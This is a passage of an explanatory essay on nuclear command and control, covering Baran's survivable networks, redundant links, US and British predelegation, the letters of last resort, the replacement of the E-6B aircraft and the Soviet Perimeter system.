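Carter also described a rocket that would carry a recorded presidential order high enough to broadcast it directly to the forces. The Air Force had built such a system, the Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS), and kept its transmitters on Minuteman missiles in Missouri until 1991. The rocket needed no surviving antenna or relay plane between itself and the forces. However, the order had to reach the launch crew, and the missile had to leave its silo before a warhead hit it. It could broadcast only while in flight, and a receiving crew that missed the message could not ask for it again. Soviet engineers also built command rockets for the Perimeter system.

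A satellite covers far more ground than an aircraft and can stay in service for years, but it depends on the ground stations that control it. In the 1980s the military planned satellites that could generate most of their own control instructions, and control stations in trucks that an enemy would struggle to find. Neither measure protects the satellite itself from an interceptor, a laser, or a nuclear explosion in space, whose X-rays and gamma rays can damage a satellite many hundreds of kilometers away.

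Because every link has such gaps, American planners follow a rule, described by Harvey, that two survivable and physically distinct links should connect the president and the forces, in both directions where possible. For example, the Milstar satellites and their successors, the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, back up the aircraft and land lines. A two-way link also lets a commander recall bombers or learn what damage they have done.

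### Paul Baran's network

*An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990) records why Baran wanted to make the network on the ground hard to destroy. When he joined RAND in 1959, both superpowers were building missiles that could be fired at short notice, and their control systems were fragile. He feared this fragility could tempt either side to fire first. He argued, as Blair did 25 years later, that a network able to survive an attack would let a government wait before responding.

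Baran also wanted a network because leaders would need one to stop a war, whether by surrendering or by accepting a surrender. An act of Congress barred RAND from studying surrender, so its researchers usually left this argument unstated.

Baran's first design needed very little new equipment. Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, had suggested passing messages from one AM radio station to the next. During the day, AM signals travel along the ground and do not depend on the ionosphere, so they would still get through if HF radio were blacked out. Baran's design added simple digital equipment at each station to repeat a short text quickly and accurately. The message needed no routing, because every station would pass it on until it had reached the whole network.

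This was enough for an order to fire or hold fire, but when Baran presented the scheme, generals objected that they had many other messages to send. He decided to design a network with more capacity than they could use.

*On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) describes that design. In a centralized network, every line runs through one hub, so a single warhead can cut off everyone. Existing long-distance networks had several hubs and were only somewhat less vulnerable. Baran proposed a grid in which each station is connected to its neighbors and no station is essential. Messages would be divided into blocks of about 1,024 bits, each with its own address. A small computer at every station would forward each block along the best available route, using recent traffic to determine which routes worked.

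Baran simulated 324 stations arranged 18 by 18 to test how many links such a grid needs. He gave every station the same chance of being destroyed and counted only the survivors still connected to the largest surviving group, so a working station cut off from that group was treated as lost. He then varied the "redundancy level", the number of links divided by the smallest number that could connect all the stations.

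At a redundancy level of about three, the network could withstand very heavy attacks and lose almost no stations beyond those destroyed. Adding more links helped little. The network held together as the attack grew, then deteriorated rapidly once damage passed a certain level. When all the stations were intact, links that were out of service half the time did little harm, so the network could use cheap ones.

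Baran also estimated what it would take to cut a grid in two. If 32 links crossed the dividing line and each weapon had a 50 percent chance of destroying its link, an attacker would need 288 weapons, or nine per link, for a better than 90 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of the nine works is 1 − 0.5^9, or 99.8 percent, and the chance that this happens at all 32 links is about 94 percent. The raid would fail if the attacker had overlooked a link or overestimated the weapons, so such a network would make uncertainty riskier for the attacker.

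These results depended on the network being able to use any route that survived the damage. Baran also simulated a more common arrangement, in which each pair of stations has three separate paths chosen in advance, and found a marked loss of communication even when the stations or links were only slightly unreliable. If each path runs through six stations, and each station has an 80 percent chance of surviving, a single path has a 26 percent chance of staying open. The chance that at least one of three such paths stays open is only 60 percent.

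AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance service, did not want to build Baran's network. Its analog telephone system never passed a call through more than five switches, because noise and distortion built up at each one. Digital equipment could regenerate the signal at each switch, but many of the company's engineers did not believe this would work. One executive, Jack Osterman, told Baran that even if it did, AT&T would not create "a competitor to ourselves". In 1966 Baran decided not to go ahead. His ideas later became associated with the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, but he told Wired that the Arpanet was not built to withstand nuclear strikes, contrary to the common story.

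### How links combine

Unlike the steps in Carter's probability tree, parallel links do not all have to work. If n independent links each have a probability p of carrying the order, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If three links each have a 50 percent chance of carrying the order, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, described this as an exponential payoff for a linear increase in the number of parts, provided that the designer chooses links whose failures are largely independent of one another.

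Suppose instead that there is a 30 percent chance of one event that would disable every link, such as a pulse that damages the same component in all the receivers. If each link still works half the time overall, it has a 71 percent chance of working when that event does not happen.

| Number of links | Chance that one gets through, independent failures | Chance that one gets through, 30% risk of a shared failure |
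|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 69.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70.0% |

The last column can never exceed 70 percent, however many links the government buys. After the first three, the government would do better to spend on reducing the shared risk.

All of the real links depend on someone with authority surviving to issue the order. According to Navy budget documents quoted by Trevithick, TACAMO aircraft can use virtually every radio band from VLF up to the AEHF satellites. That protects against jamming or a blackout on one band, but all those radios are lost if the plane crashes or never takes off. The airborne missions to submarines and to silo missiles both use the E-6B, so a fault that grounded that type of aircraft would weaken both.

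Without fighting a nuclear war, nobody can measure the risk that the links would fail together. A defender with three links may therefore unknowingly have little more protection than one would provide.

### Replacing the old links

The U.S. Navy's E-6Bs first entered service in an earlier version, starting in 1989, and are among the last aircraft built based on the Boeing 707 airliner. They are increasingly hard to maintain. The E-130J, a converted four-engine C-130J-30 transport, is to replace them for the TACAMO mission. In December 2024, the Navy chose Northrop Grumman to develop it under a contract worth $3.459 billion.

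The propeller-driven C-130 is slower than the E-6B, a converted airliner, so it takes longer to reach its station, and it cannot fly as high. Line-of-sight radio range grows with the square root of altitude, so a plane that flies a quarter lower loses about 13 percent of that range. But the C-130 can use many small or rough airfields that the E-6B cannot, so an attacker would have more places to hit before takeoff, and the crew would have more places to land afterward.

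The Navy also plans to replace its 16 E-6Bs with 31 E-130Js, according to an April 2026 Pentagon report cited in TWZ's *Navy 'Doomsday Plane' Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js*. The estimated cost is $732.8 million per aircraft including development, or about $22.7 billion for the fleet, slightly below the December 2024 estimate.

The schedule has slipped, although the cost estimate has not grown. The Navy has put off its decision to start limited production by about a year, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Technical reviewers had warned in September 2024 that the communications equipment would be difficult to fit into the C-130, and contractors are now redesigning existing equipment to make it lighter. The program office told the auditors that the work was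 on track and followed recommended practices, but it supplied no documents to support this. The development contract reimburses the contractor's costs, which leaves the government with more of the financial risk.

Seapower's *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for next-generation TACAMO fleet* (2026) reports that the Navy received the program's first airframe on October 15, 2026, a new transport that Northrop Grumman must still convert. Singsit's *Northrop Grumman wins $1.1bn US Navy contract for E-130J test aircraft* (2026) reports that in November the Navy added $1.13 billion to the contract for three test aircraft and initial spares. According to Trevithick, the critical design review is scheduled for the end of 2027 and the production decision for April 2029. Operational testing will not begin before June 2033, when the oldest E-6s will have been in service for 44 years.

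The Pentagon report also lists a risk to the E-130J's "operational availability", or how often the planes would be ready to fly. The details are classified, as is the date when the first aircraft should be ready for service, so foreign governments can follow the delays in public documents without learning how many relay aircraft they would face on a given day.

The Air Force is replacing the E-4B separately. It awarded Sierra Nevada Corporation a $13.08 billion contract in April 2024, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Awards $13 Billion Contract for New ‘Doomsday’ Planes* gave 2036 as the completion date. The new aircraft, the E-4C, is also a converted Boeing 747. It will have the same broad job, keeping the government running from the air, so it will need the same warning to take off.

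In July 2025 the Space Force gave Boeing a $2.8 billion contract to build the first Evolved Strategic Satellite Communications satellites, a system meant to take over the nuclear role of the AEHF satellites. TWZ expects that more nuclear command functions could move into space. That would give the forces links that do not depend on runways, but it would also make satellites a more valuable target. Such programs tend to take a long time. GAO found that the Pentagon's major weapon programs now need more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and that several had delayed important steps without changing their delivery dates.

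The E-130J will not take over the Looking Glass mission. The Air Force is in the early stages of finding a separate replacement and may add the equipment to the E-4C. With a different type of aircraft, a fault in the Navy's planes would no longer affect the airborne link to the silos. The Air Force has not decided how many aircraft it needs, and for now the same 16 E-6Bs must cover both missions.

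## Orders issued in advance to American and British commanders

The United States and Britain both prepared for the possibility that nobody with authority would be alive to send an order. American presidents relied on predelegation, which left the decision to a surviving senior officer. British prime ministers leave a standing order in a handwritten letter locked in the safe of each missile submarine.

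### What Eisenhower authorized

President Dwight Eisenhower first gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in April 1956, under stated conditions, against bombers attacking American territory. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorization, which the State and Defense departments took more than two years to turn into detailed instructions. He approved the instructions in late 1959 for the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

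The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the version for the bomber force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the commander that he could use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a successor. He could do so to defend the United States and its waters, to defend American forces abroad, or to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States. He could retaliate only if he had confirmed the attack through procedures approved by the president and could not reach the Joint Chiefs. His authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* describes a February 1957 draft that also limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and required them to report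 any use at once.

Eisenhower edited the drafts himself. At a meeting in June 1958, he said that giving the authority to a "local commander" would be "getting pretty far out" (Burr 2001). John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, warned that the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody. In November 1959 he told Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

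The hardest part of drafting the orders was defining an attack. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, Lay examined the August 1958 draft for the White House. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat, yet it gave as an example one submarine trying to slip into a major American port. It let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc, but Lay asked whether, during a war in the Middle East, it might belong to a country there. The draft also let commanders defend themselves by hitting attacking forces inside Soviet territory. Lay noted that, with long-range weapons, such defense could amount to retaliation.

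In the later text, Eisenhower excluded minor incidents, but an attack on American forces overseas did not have to be nuclear to justify a nuclear response. Burr points out that if Soviet-bloc troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first.

### Kennedy, Johnson and "Furtherance"

In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, who later wrote about existential deterrence, warned President Kennedy that under these instructions a subordinate commander who could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force, and they still applied during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

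Three months after that crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide to respond. The National Security Archive suggests that the crisis may have persuaded him, since the Air Force had blundered by test-firing an intercontinental missile during it. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended an updated version of the instructions, and President Johnson approved it. Bundy summarized the new version for Johnson in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

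| Emergency | What the commander could attack | Whether he had to try to reach the president first |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | The attacking aircraft or missiles | No, if the delay would let the attack through |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | The ships or submarines about to fire | No, if the delay would let the attack through |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that has already happened | The Soviet Union | Yes, by every effort |
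| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Yes, by every effort that did not endanger his command |

Commanders had most freedom where the weapons would explode in the upper atmosphere or at sea. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that the decision to use them was much less serious when only military forces would be hit. A National Security Archive commentary on the memo interprets the ban on striking Soviet territory, in the last row, as an attempt to keep a clash over a place such as Berlin from automatically becoming a general nuclear war.

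The instructions for retaliation were much cruder. In March 1964, General Andrew Goodpaster of the Joint Staff explained that a commander who could not reach the president would strike every ally of Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia, the National Security Archive (2018) reports. The regular war plan let a living president withhold strikes on China, Albania, Bulgaria or Romania, but the commander's instructions included no such option. A 1961 estimate put casualties from a full attack at 71 percent of the population in Soviet cities and 53 percent in Chinese cities.

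*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the instructions, code-named "Furtherance". They called for a nearly automatic full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or put him out of reach. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of these orders, "This was dangerous." On October 14, 1968, President Johnson's advisers asked him to change them, and he approved the change the next day. Under the new version, a commander could make a limited response against the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

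Much less is public about what followed. Bruce Blair found that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. He later wrote that President Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, quietly cut it back around 1993 but left the codes in military hands. When the first documents came out in 1998, the White House would not comment, but the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed. In 2016 a State Department advisory board wrote that there was "no pre-delegation of release authority", but that arrangements for when senior leaders could not be reached, the case for which Eisenhower wrote his instructions, "might be an exception".

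### Ellsberg's objections

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the most legitimate purpose of predelegation was to ensure that the Soviet Union could not paralyze American forces by killing the president or destroying Washington. He found it paradoxical that the government kept predelegation secret, because an enemy who does not know about it may still expect such an attack to work.

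Predelegation raised the chance that retaliation would get through, which is p in the earlier comparison between striking and waiting. But only the Soviet leaders' estimate of p could deter them, and the US government tried hard not to change that estimate. During the 1964 election campaign, after the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater spoke about predelegation, Johnson denied that such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, and Johnson did not correct the record.

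The secrecy worked at least within the United States. In 1976 a retired vice admiral, Gerald Miller, told Congress that he seriously doubted Eisenhower had ever delegated his authority in this way. According to Burr, even the people who wrote top-secret studies of weaknesses in the command system were not free to discuss delegation, so some official assessments had to leave out the measure meant to make up for those weaknesses. Soviet intelligence may have known more, or Soviet planners may have assumed that American generals would act on their own, but nobody has shown that either was the case.

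Ellsberg also objected to how far the authority had spread. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, lost contact with Washington for part of every day because of ordinary communications trouble. Felt had delegated the authority to officers below him for use under similar conditions, and they regularly lost contact with his headquarters in Hawaii. Eisenhower had insisted in December 1958 that nobody delegate it further without his specific approval. If Ellsberg's account is right, Eisenhower's controls on the wording had failed to limit who could use the authority.

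Allies were one reason for the secrecy, as Dulles had foreseen. In 1962 the British defense minister asked NATO's supreme commanders for Europe and the Atlantic to promise not to order British officers to use nuclear weapons until they were satisfied that the British government agreed. *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a post on the British defense blog Thin Pinstriped Line, quotes a file recording that he never received a reply. Both commanders were American officers who also headed the US European and Atlantic commands and therefore held Eisenhower's advance authority, so a frank answer would have been awkward.

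### Britain's deputies

Britain also predelegated authority to order a nuclear strike in the years when bombers carried its nuclear weapons. Declassified files quoted by Thin Pinstriped Line describe a review around 1961, after which prime ministers were to name at least two "nuclear deputies". In a crisis, one would stay in London and the other would go to Bomber Command's headquarters. Planners also made sure the prime minister's driver had enough coins to use roadside emergency telephones. If nuclear weapons had hit Britain and no minister had yet authorized retaliation, the head of Bomber Command could order it himself.

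In June 1983 the cabinet secretary, Robert Armstrong, prepared a secret brief for whoever won that month's general election. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command still had authority to retaliate if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach any political authority. Armstrong explained that this was because tactical bombers could survive only by taking off, and they would soon run out of fuel. Polaris missile submarines, by then Britain's main deterrent, could wait, so the admiral in charge of the fleet needed no such authority.

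Britain relied on a succession of politicians to control its submarines. The first deputy would cover for the prime minister in London. The second would go to the fleet headquarters at Northwood and take over if contact with both was lost. Ministers could also send out small groups of officials, code-named PEBBLE, each led by a senior minister who could form a new government. The most senior surviving minister would then control the submarines.

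These arrangements needed time, because the prime minister was to appoint the deputies formally only as tension rose, and members of the PEBBLE groups did not know in peacetime that they had been chosen. Northwood is only a few miles from central London, so an attack on the capital would probably have destroyed it too. A surprise attack could therefore have left nobody to command Britain's submarines at sea.

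### The letters of last resort

A new British prime minister leaves submarine commanders written instructions in case of nuclear war. After the head of the armed forces explains what a Trident missile can do, the prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the four Vanguard-class submarines. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* describes how each crew keeps its letter sealed in a safe inside another safe. Officials destroy the previous prime minister's letters unopened.

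Under Armstrong's brief, if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all the navy's broadcasts had been silent for four hours, a Polaris captain would open an envelope from the commander of the fleet. It stated the conditions for opening a second envelope, from the prime minister. The present checks are secret. According to TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*, a captain tries several methods of picking up naval and defense ministry transmissions and listens for new episodes of *Today*, the BBC's morning radio news program. The captain then waits for a set period, rumored to be a few days, before opening the prime minister's letter.

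A prime minister is said to have four choices:

- order the captain to retaliate;
- order the captain not to retaliate;
- put the submarine under the command of an ally, such as the United States or Australia;
- leave the decision to the captain.

The last of these is predelegation in all but name, since the captain gets the authority and no guidance on how to use it.

Former office-holders have disagreed about whether they would have retaliated. In *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC radio documentary, former prime minister James Callaghan says that he would have given the order if he had thought it necessary, but that he could never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, a former defense secretary who had been one of Harold Wilson's deputies, said that he would not have retaliated. According to Naval Gazing (2026), Tony Blair was irritated that a submarine that had sailed shortly before he took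 office in 1997 was still carrying John Major's letter.

Armstrong argued that the letters supported deterrence, because Britain would not have a deterrent that was "credible in all circumstances" if it made no provision for the loss of its whole government and the Russians found out. Thin Pinstriped Line argues that the letters matter much less than their reputation suggests, because a surprise attack big enough to destroy every other route would need secret preparations on a scale that Western intelligence could hardly miss.

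### What an attacker can find out

The British government publicly acknowledges that the letters exist. When Andy Burnham became prime minister on July 20, 2026, the Italian newspaper Il Post described his duty to write them in *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), as did Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, in *Какие письма пишут британские премьеры при вступлении в должность* (2026) ("What letters British prime ministers write on taking office").

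In July 2026 the journalist Tom Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence whether the reported options for the prime minister's letters to submarine captains were genuine, and officials found no information. Pashby's article, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, also reports the officials' view that the government does not keep old letters. *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders* (Pashby, 2026) reports that in August the Cabinet Office admitted it had information about the options but refused to release it on national security grounds.

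Suppose a foreign planner believes that the four choices are equally likely, and that an ally or a captain left to decide would retaliate half the time. The chance that the letter leads to retaliation is then

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5

If there is also a 90 percent chance that a submarine survives and can carry out its instructions, an attack that kills the entire British government still carries a 45 percent chance of retaliation. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would make attacking far riskier than waiting in calm times.

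If a prime minister announced an order to retaliate and was believed, an attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation would rise from 45 to 90 percent. Secrecy therefore deters less than a credible announcement would, but it protects a country whose prime minister has privately decided against retaliating. The estimate stays at 45 percent even if all four letters forbid a launch, as long as the prime minister never reveals this. Destroying the letters unread also helps, because old letters would show foreign planners how British leaders tend to choose.

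Under Eisenhower and Johnson, an attacker was not supposed to know that any American general could use nuclear weapons on his own authority. Documents released since 1998 have moved the United States closer to the British position, because other governments now know that presidents delegated this authority for decades but cannot tell whether the current one does.

### Telling an attack from a fault

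Both methods depend on someone correctly interpreting silence. The State Department's text of the *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* is heavily censored, but the memorandum required the commander to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and to try them all. He could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communication was impossible. Silence therefore counted as evidence of war, in a decade when Felt's headquarters lost touch with Washington every day.

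A silent channel is weak evidence on its own. Let a be the chance, in a given week, of an attack that silences every British transmitter. Let f be the chance that an ordinary fault silences any one channel, and s the chance of a single fault that silences them all. If n channels are silent, and ordinary faults are independent, the probability of an attack is approximately

P = a / (a + fⁿ + s)

The table uses assumed values of 1 in 100,000 for a and 1 in 1,000 for f. The last column adds a 1 in 100,000 chance that the submarine's own receiving equipment has failed without the crew noticing.

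| Silent channels | Probability of an attack, no shared fault | Probability of an attack, with a possible receiver fault |
|---|---|---|
| One naval broadcast | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The naval broadcast and BBC radio | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| Both of these and a separate ministry channel | 99.99% | 50.0% |

The BBC check is useful because a civilian station has little in common with a naval transmitter. Silence on more British channels would not show whether the submarine's own receiver was broken. Picking up a foreign station would prove that the receiver worked, and the station's news bulletins would presumably mention it if London had been destroyed.

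Waiting helps even more. If engineers repaired half of all remaining faults every four hours, only about one fault in 4,000 would last another two days. If a single channel were still silent then, the probability of an attack would be about 98 percent. The rumored wait of a few days would therefore be much better than the four hours of 1983, although the Polaris captain also had to satisfy the second set of conditions.

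War would make the calculation less reliable. An enemy could jam the broadcasts or destroy naval transmitters with conventional weapons and leave the government intact. A captain who already feared nuclear war would also need less evidence to believe that it had started. Blair showed this effect for officers watching warning screens.

### Misuse, and orders nobody can take back

Predelegation risks not only unauthorized use but also use by someone "confused in the fog of battle", as Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017. Eisenhower guarded against misuse mainly by choosing a few senior officers, having Gates brief them and trusting them to stay within their written instructions. Britain's two envelopes add a check on the captain's judgment, because a captain who follows the rules does not see the prime minister's decision until the fleet commander's conditions are met. But the submarine already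 carries everything it needs to fire, so the physical obstacle to misuse is that the captain needs the crew's help to launch.

An order written in advance may also be wrong for the war that comes. In 1964 the regular American war plan already allowed a president to spare China, but Johnson did not give commanders acting in his absence the same choice until 1968. A British prime minister has to write the letter without knowing who will attack, how badly or why. It may be out of date before anyone opens it, since nobody can replace it during a patrol.

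Bombers offered some protection against such errors. Eisenhower instructed the Atlantic commander to warn crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. British bombers could take off within 90 seconds and then wait short of a "go line", which they were not to cross without another order. A missile cannot turn back. After a real attack, a captain who was out of contact might prepare to fire while a surviving minister was trying to arrange a ceasefire. Soviet engineers faced the same problem with Perimeter, which automated part of the process.

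Of the four reported British choices, placing the submarine under an ally's command comes closest to solving the problem of deciding in advance, because it leaves the decision to a working government that would probably know who had attacked and whether the war was still going on. But it works only if an ally has survived, the captain can reach it, and its leaders are willing to decide whether to retaliate on behalf of a country that may no longer exist.

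## The Soviet Perimeter system

In January 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system that combined launch authority delegated in advance with equipment for sending the launch order. It was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles would fire even if an American attack had killed everyone entitled to launch them. Some called it *Mertvaya Ruka*, the "Dead Hand". In a crisis, a leader could switch it on. Officers in a protected bunker could then decide whether to retaliate, but only if sensors had detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed.

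Nearly all public information about Perimeter comes from a few former Soviet officials and the Western writers who interviewed them. The best-known of these officials is Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who helped to develop the system. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) quotes him calling Perimeter "very, very nice" because it took "unique responsibility" away from politicians and generals.

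### Why Moscow built it

In 1967 Soviet engineers first attempted a system called Signal, which let headquarters send any of 30 prepared orders to the missile units. Signal made orders faster to send, but someone at headquarters still had to be alive to send them. In 1974 the Defense Ministry ordered work on a rocket that could transmit launch orders after headquarters was destroyed. Test flights began in 1979. Six of the seven launches succeeded, and one partly succeeded.

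While Soviet engineers developed Perimeter, the warning time their leaders could expect was shrinking. American submarines could fire from much closer than silos in the United States could, but their early Polaris and Poseidon missiles were too inaccurate to threaten much besides cities. The Trident C4, which entered service in 1979, was more accurate, and its successor, the D5, was about as accurate as a land-based missile. From late 1983 the United States also stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners feared that these could hit command posts around Moscow within minutes.

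President Reagan's policies made an American first strike seem more likely to Moscow. Thompson's article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Soviets Built a Doomsday Machine; It's Still Alive*, describes how Soviet leaders came to believe that the new administration was ready to fight a nuclear war, and then that it was willing to start one. Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space added to the alarm. A leaky shield would have been of little use against the whole Soviet arsenal, but it might have stopped a few missiles fired in disorder after such a strike.

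These fears explain the urgency of the early 1980s better than they explain the system's origin. The order to develop the rocket came in 1974, seven years before Reagan took office and nine years before the first Pershing II arrived. Soviet planners must already have thought that an attack might leave nobody at headquarters to give an order. The new missiles later gave them a more specific reason to worry.

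### From activation to launch

In the version that Yarynich gave Thompson, Perimeter works through a series of conditions:

1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis. By most accounts, it is normally off.
2. A network of sensors checks for the seismic shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If the readings point to an explosion, the system tests whether any communication link to the war room of the General Staff, the military's central command, still works.
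4. If a link works, and a set time passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because officials who could order retaliation are presumably still alive. Thompson puts this time at somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour.
5. If all the links are dead, authority to launch passes at once to whoever is on duty in the bunker.

The officers in the bunker can then fire the command rockets. Each rocket carries a radio transmitter of about 1.4 tonnes instead of a warhead. The transmitter is built to work through jamming and the effects of nuclear explosions. As the rocket flies over the country, it broadcasts launch orders to the surviving missiles. The American rocket relay based in Missouri worked on the same principle.

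Accounts differ on where the command post is and how many people staff it. In 1993 Bruce Blair described deep bunkers south of Moscow, with others in reserve, which would send low-frequency signals to the rockets through underground antennas. The rockets would then signal silos, mobile launchers and bombers directly, and submarines through radio relays. Other reports place the command post under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. Both may be right, since Kosvinsky could be one of Blair's reserve sites. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the late Cold War arms race, describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in its summary of Thompson's article, mentions a single man with a launch button.

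Because of the first condition, Perimeter would be switched off if an attack came in peacetime without warning. It was therefore suited to a crisis in which leaders feared an attack, or to the few minutes between a warning and the first explosion. A leader could switch it on in less time than it takes to choose a war plan, and could switch it off again if the warning proved false.

### Whether a human crew must decide

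According to Yarynich, people make the final decision to launch. Other former officials gave contradictory evidence when the American defense contractor BDM interviewed them in the early 1990s.

General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told BDM in 1992 that Russia had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically, triggered by light, radioactivity and pressure, even if every command center had been destroyed. He said leaders would activate it only during a crisis. General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on strategy, said the same year that the military had considered such a system but rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic system but that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had turned it down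 on Korobushin's advice. Vitaly Katayev, who had worked on arms policy for the Communist Party's Central Committee, said in 1993 that the Dead Hand was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s but not completely automatic.

Much of the contradiction disappears if there were two designs. Hoffman says that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version but decided that it was crazy. Danilevich and Surikov could have been describing this design, which Akhromeyev rejected, while Katayev and Yarynich could have been describing the one that went into service with a crew. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, also concludes that a launch requires human action. Korobushin's statement still does not fit. He was senior enough to know, but he is the only one of these officials who said that the deployed system needed no human decision to launch.

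Some of the confusion probably comes from the word "automatic", which can describe either the decision to retaliate or the way the order reaches the missiles. Blair said in 1993 that many Russian missiles could be fired automatically, and in 2007 he called the system "semi-automatic". Both statements can be true if officers decide to fire the command rockets and the missiles then launch without any action by their own crews. American launch crews can refuse an order they distrust, but if Soviet missiles launched directly on the rocket's signal, only the officers in the one bunker would exercise any judgment.

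Those officers would be working underground with a few indicators, no superior to ask and standing instructions to retaliate. No Soviet or Russian crew has ever been in that position, so nobody can say how much judgment the officers would exercise or whether they would fire.

### Why a leader might wait

Perimeter's defenders say it made nuclear war less likely because it gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and see whether anything exploded, instead of launching under attack. Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, whom Thompson interviewed, said that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", since there would be revenge no matter what happened.

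A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let w be the probability that a warning is true. If it is true and the leader waits, he keeps a share r of the retaliation that he could have launched immediately. Let R be the value he places on full retaliation, and L the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake. Firing at once looks better to him when

w(1 − r)R > (1 − w)L

so he will fire only if he believes the warning with a probability greater than

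w* = L / (L + (1 − r)R)

Suppose he values retaliation as highly as he fears a mistaken war, so R and L are equal. If waiting preserves only 20 percent of his retaliation, he will fire once he is more than 56 percent sure of the warning. If waiting preserves 90 percent, he needs to be 91 percent sure. If waiting preserved all of it, he would need to be certain.

How much Perimeter helps depends on how much the leader wants revenge. If he considers a mistaken war ten times as bad as a failure to retaliate, he will wait until he is 93 percent sure of an attack even without Perimeter, and the system raises that threshold only to 99 percent. Perimeter therefore helps most when the leader is impulsive or vengeful, or is under pressure from generals who are, and these are the people Zheleznyakov had in mind.

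Perimeter also can't protect the missiles themselves, so it can send a launch order only to those that survive an attack. An immediate launch avoids the risk of losing either the missiles or the ability to order their use. This difference may not have mattered much in 1985, when the Soviet Union had thousands of strategic warheads and a fifth of them could have ruined the United States. With a much smaller arsenal, or against better American missile defenses, a leader would again have a reason to fire early.

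No public record shows a Soviet or Russian leader who decided to wait because Perimeter was on. Danilevich instead saw launch under attack as a substitute for the Dead Hand. He told BDM that better early warning and readier missiles had made an automatic system unnecessary. Russia also kept its procedures for a quick launch after 1985. In January 1995, officers who could not at first identify a Norwegian scientific rocket on radar activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Perimeter had been in service for ten years, but Yeltsin still had to decide whether to fire, and he chose not to.

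### False readings and loss of control

Perimeter's sensors are less prone to false alarms than early-warning satellites and radars, which rely on ambiguous signals from thousands of kilometers away. The sensors detect explosions on the ground, and a warhead that explodes nearby leaves several kinds of evidence at once. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported five missiles approaching from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. The same mistake could not have set off Perimeter, because there were no explosions to detect.

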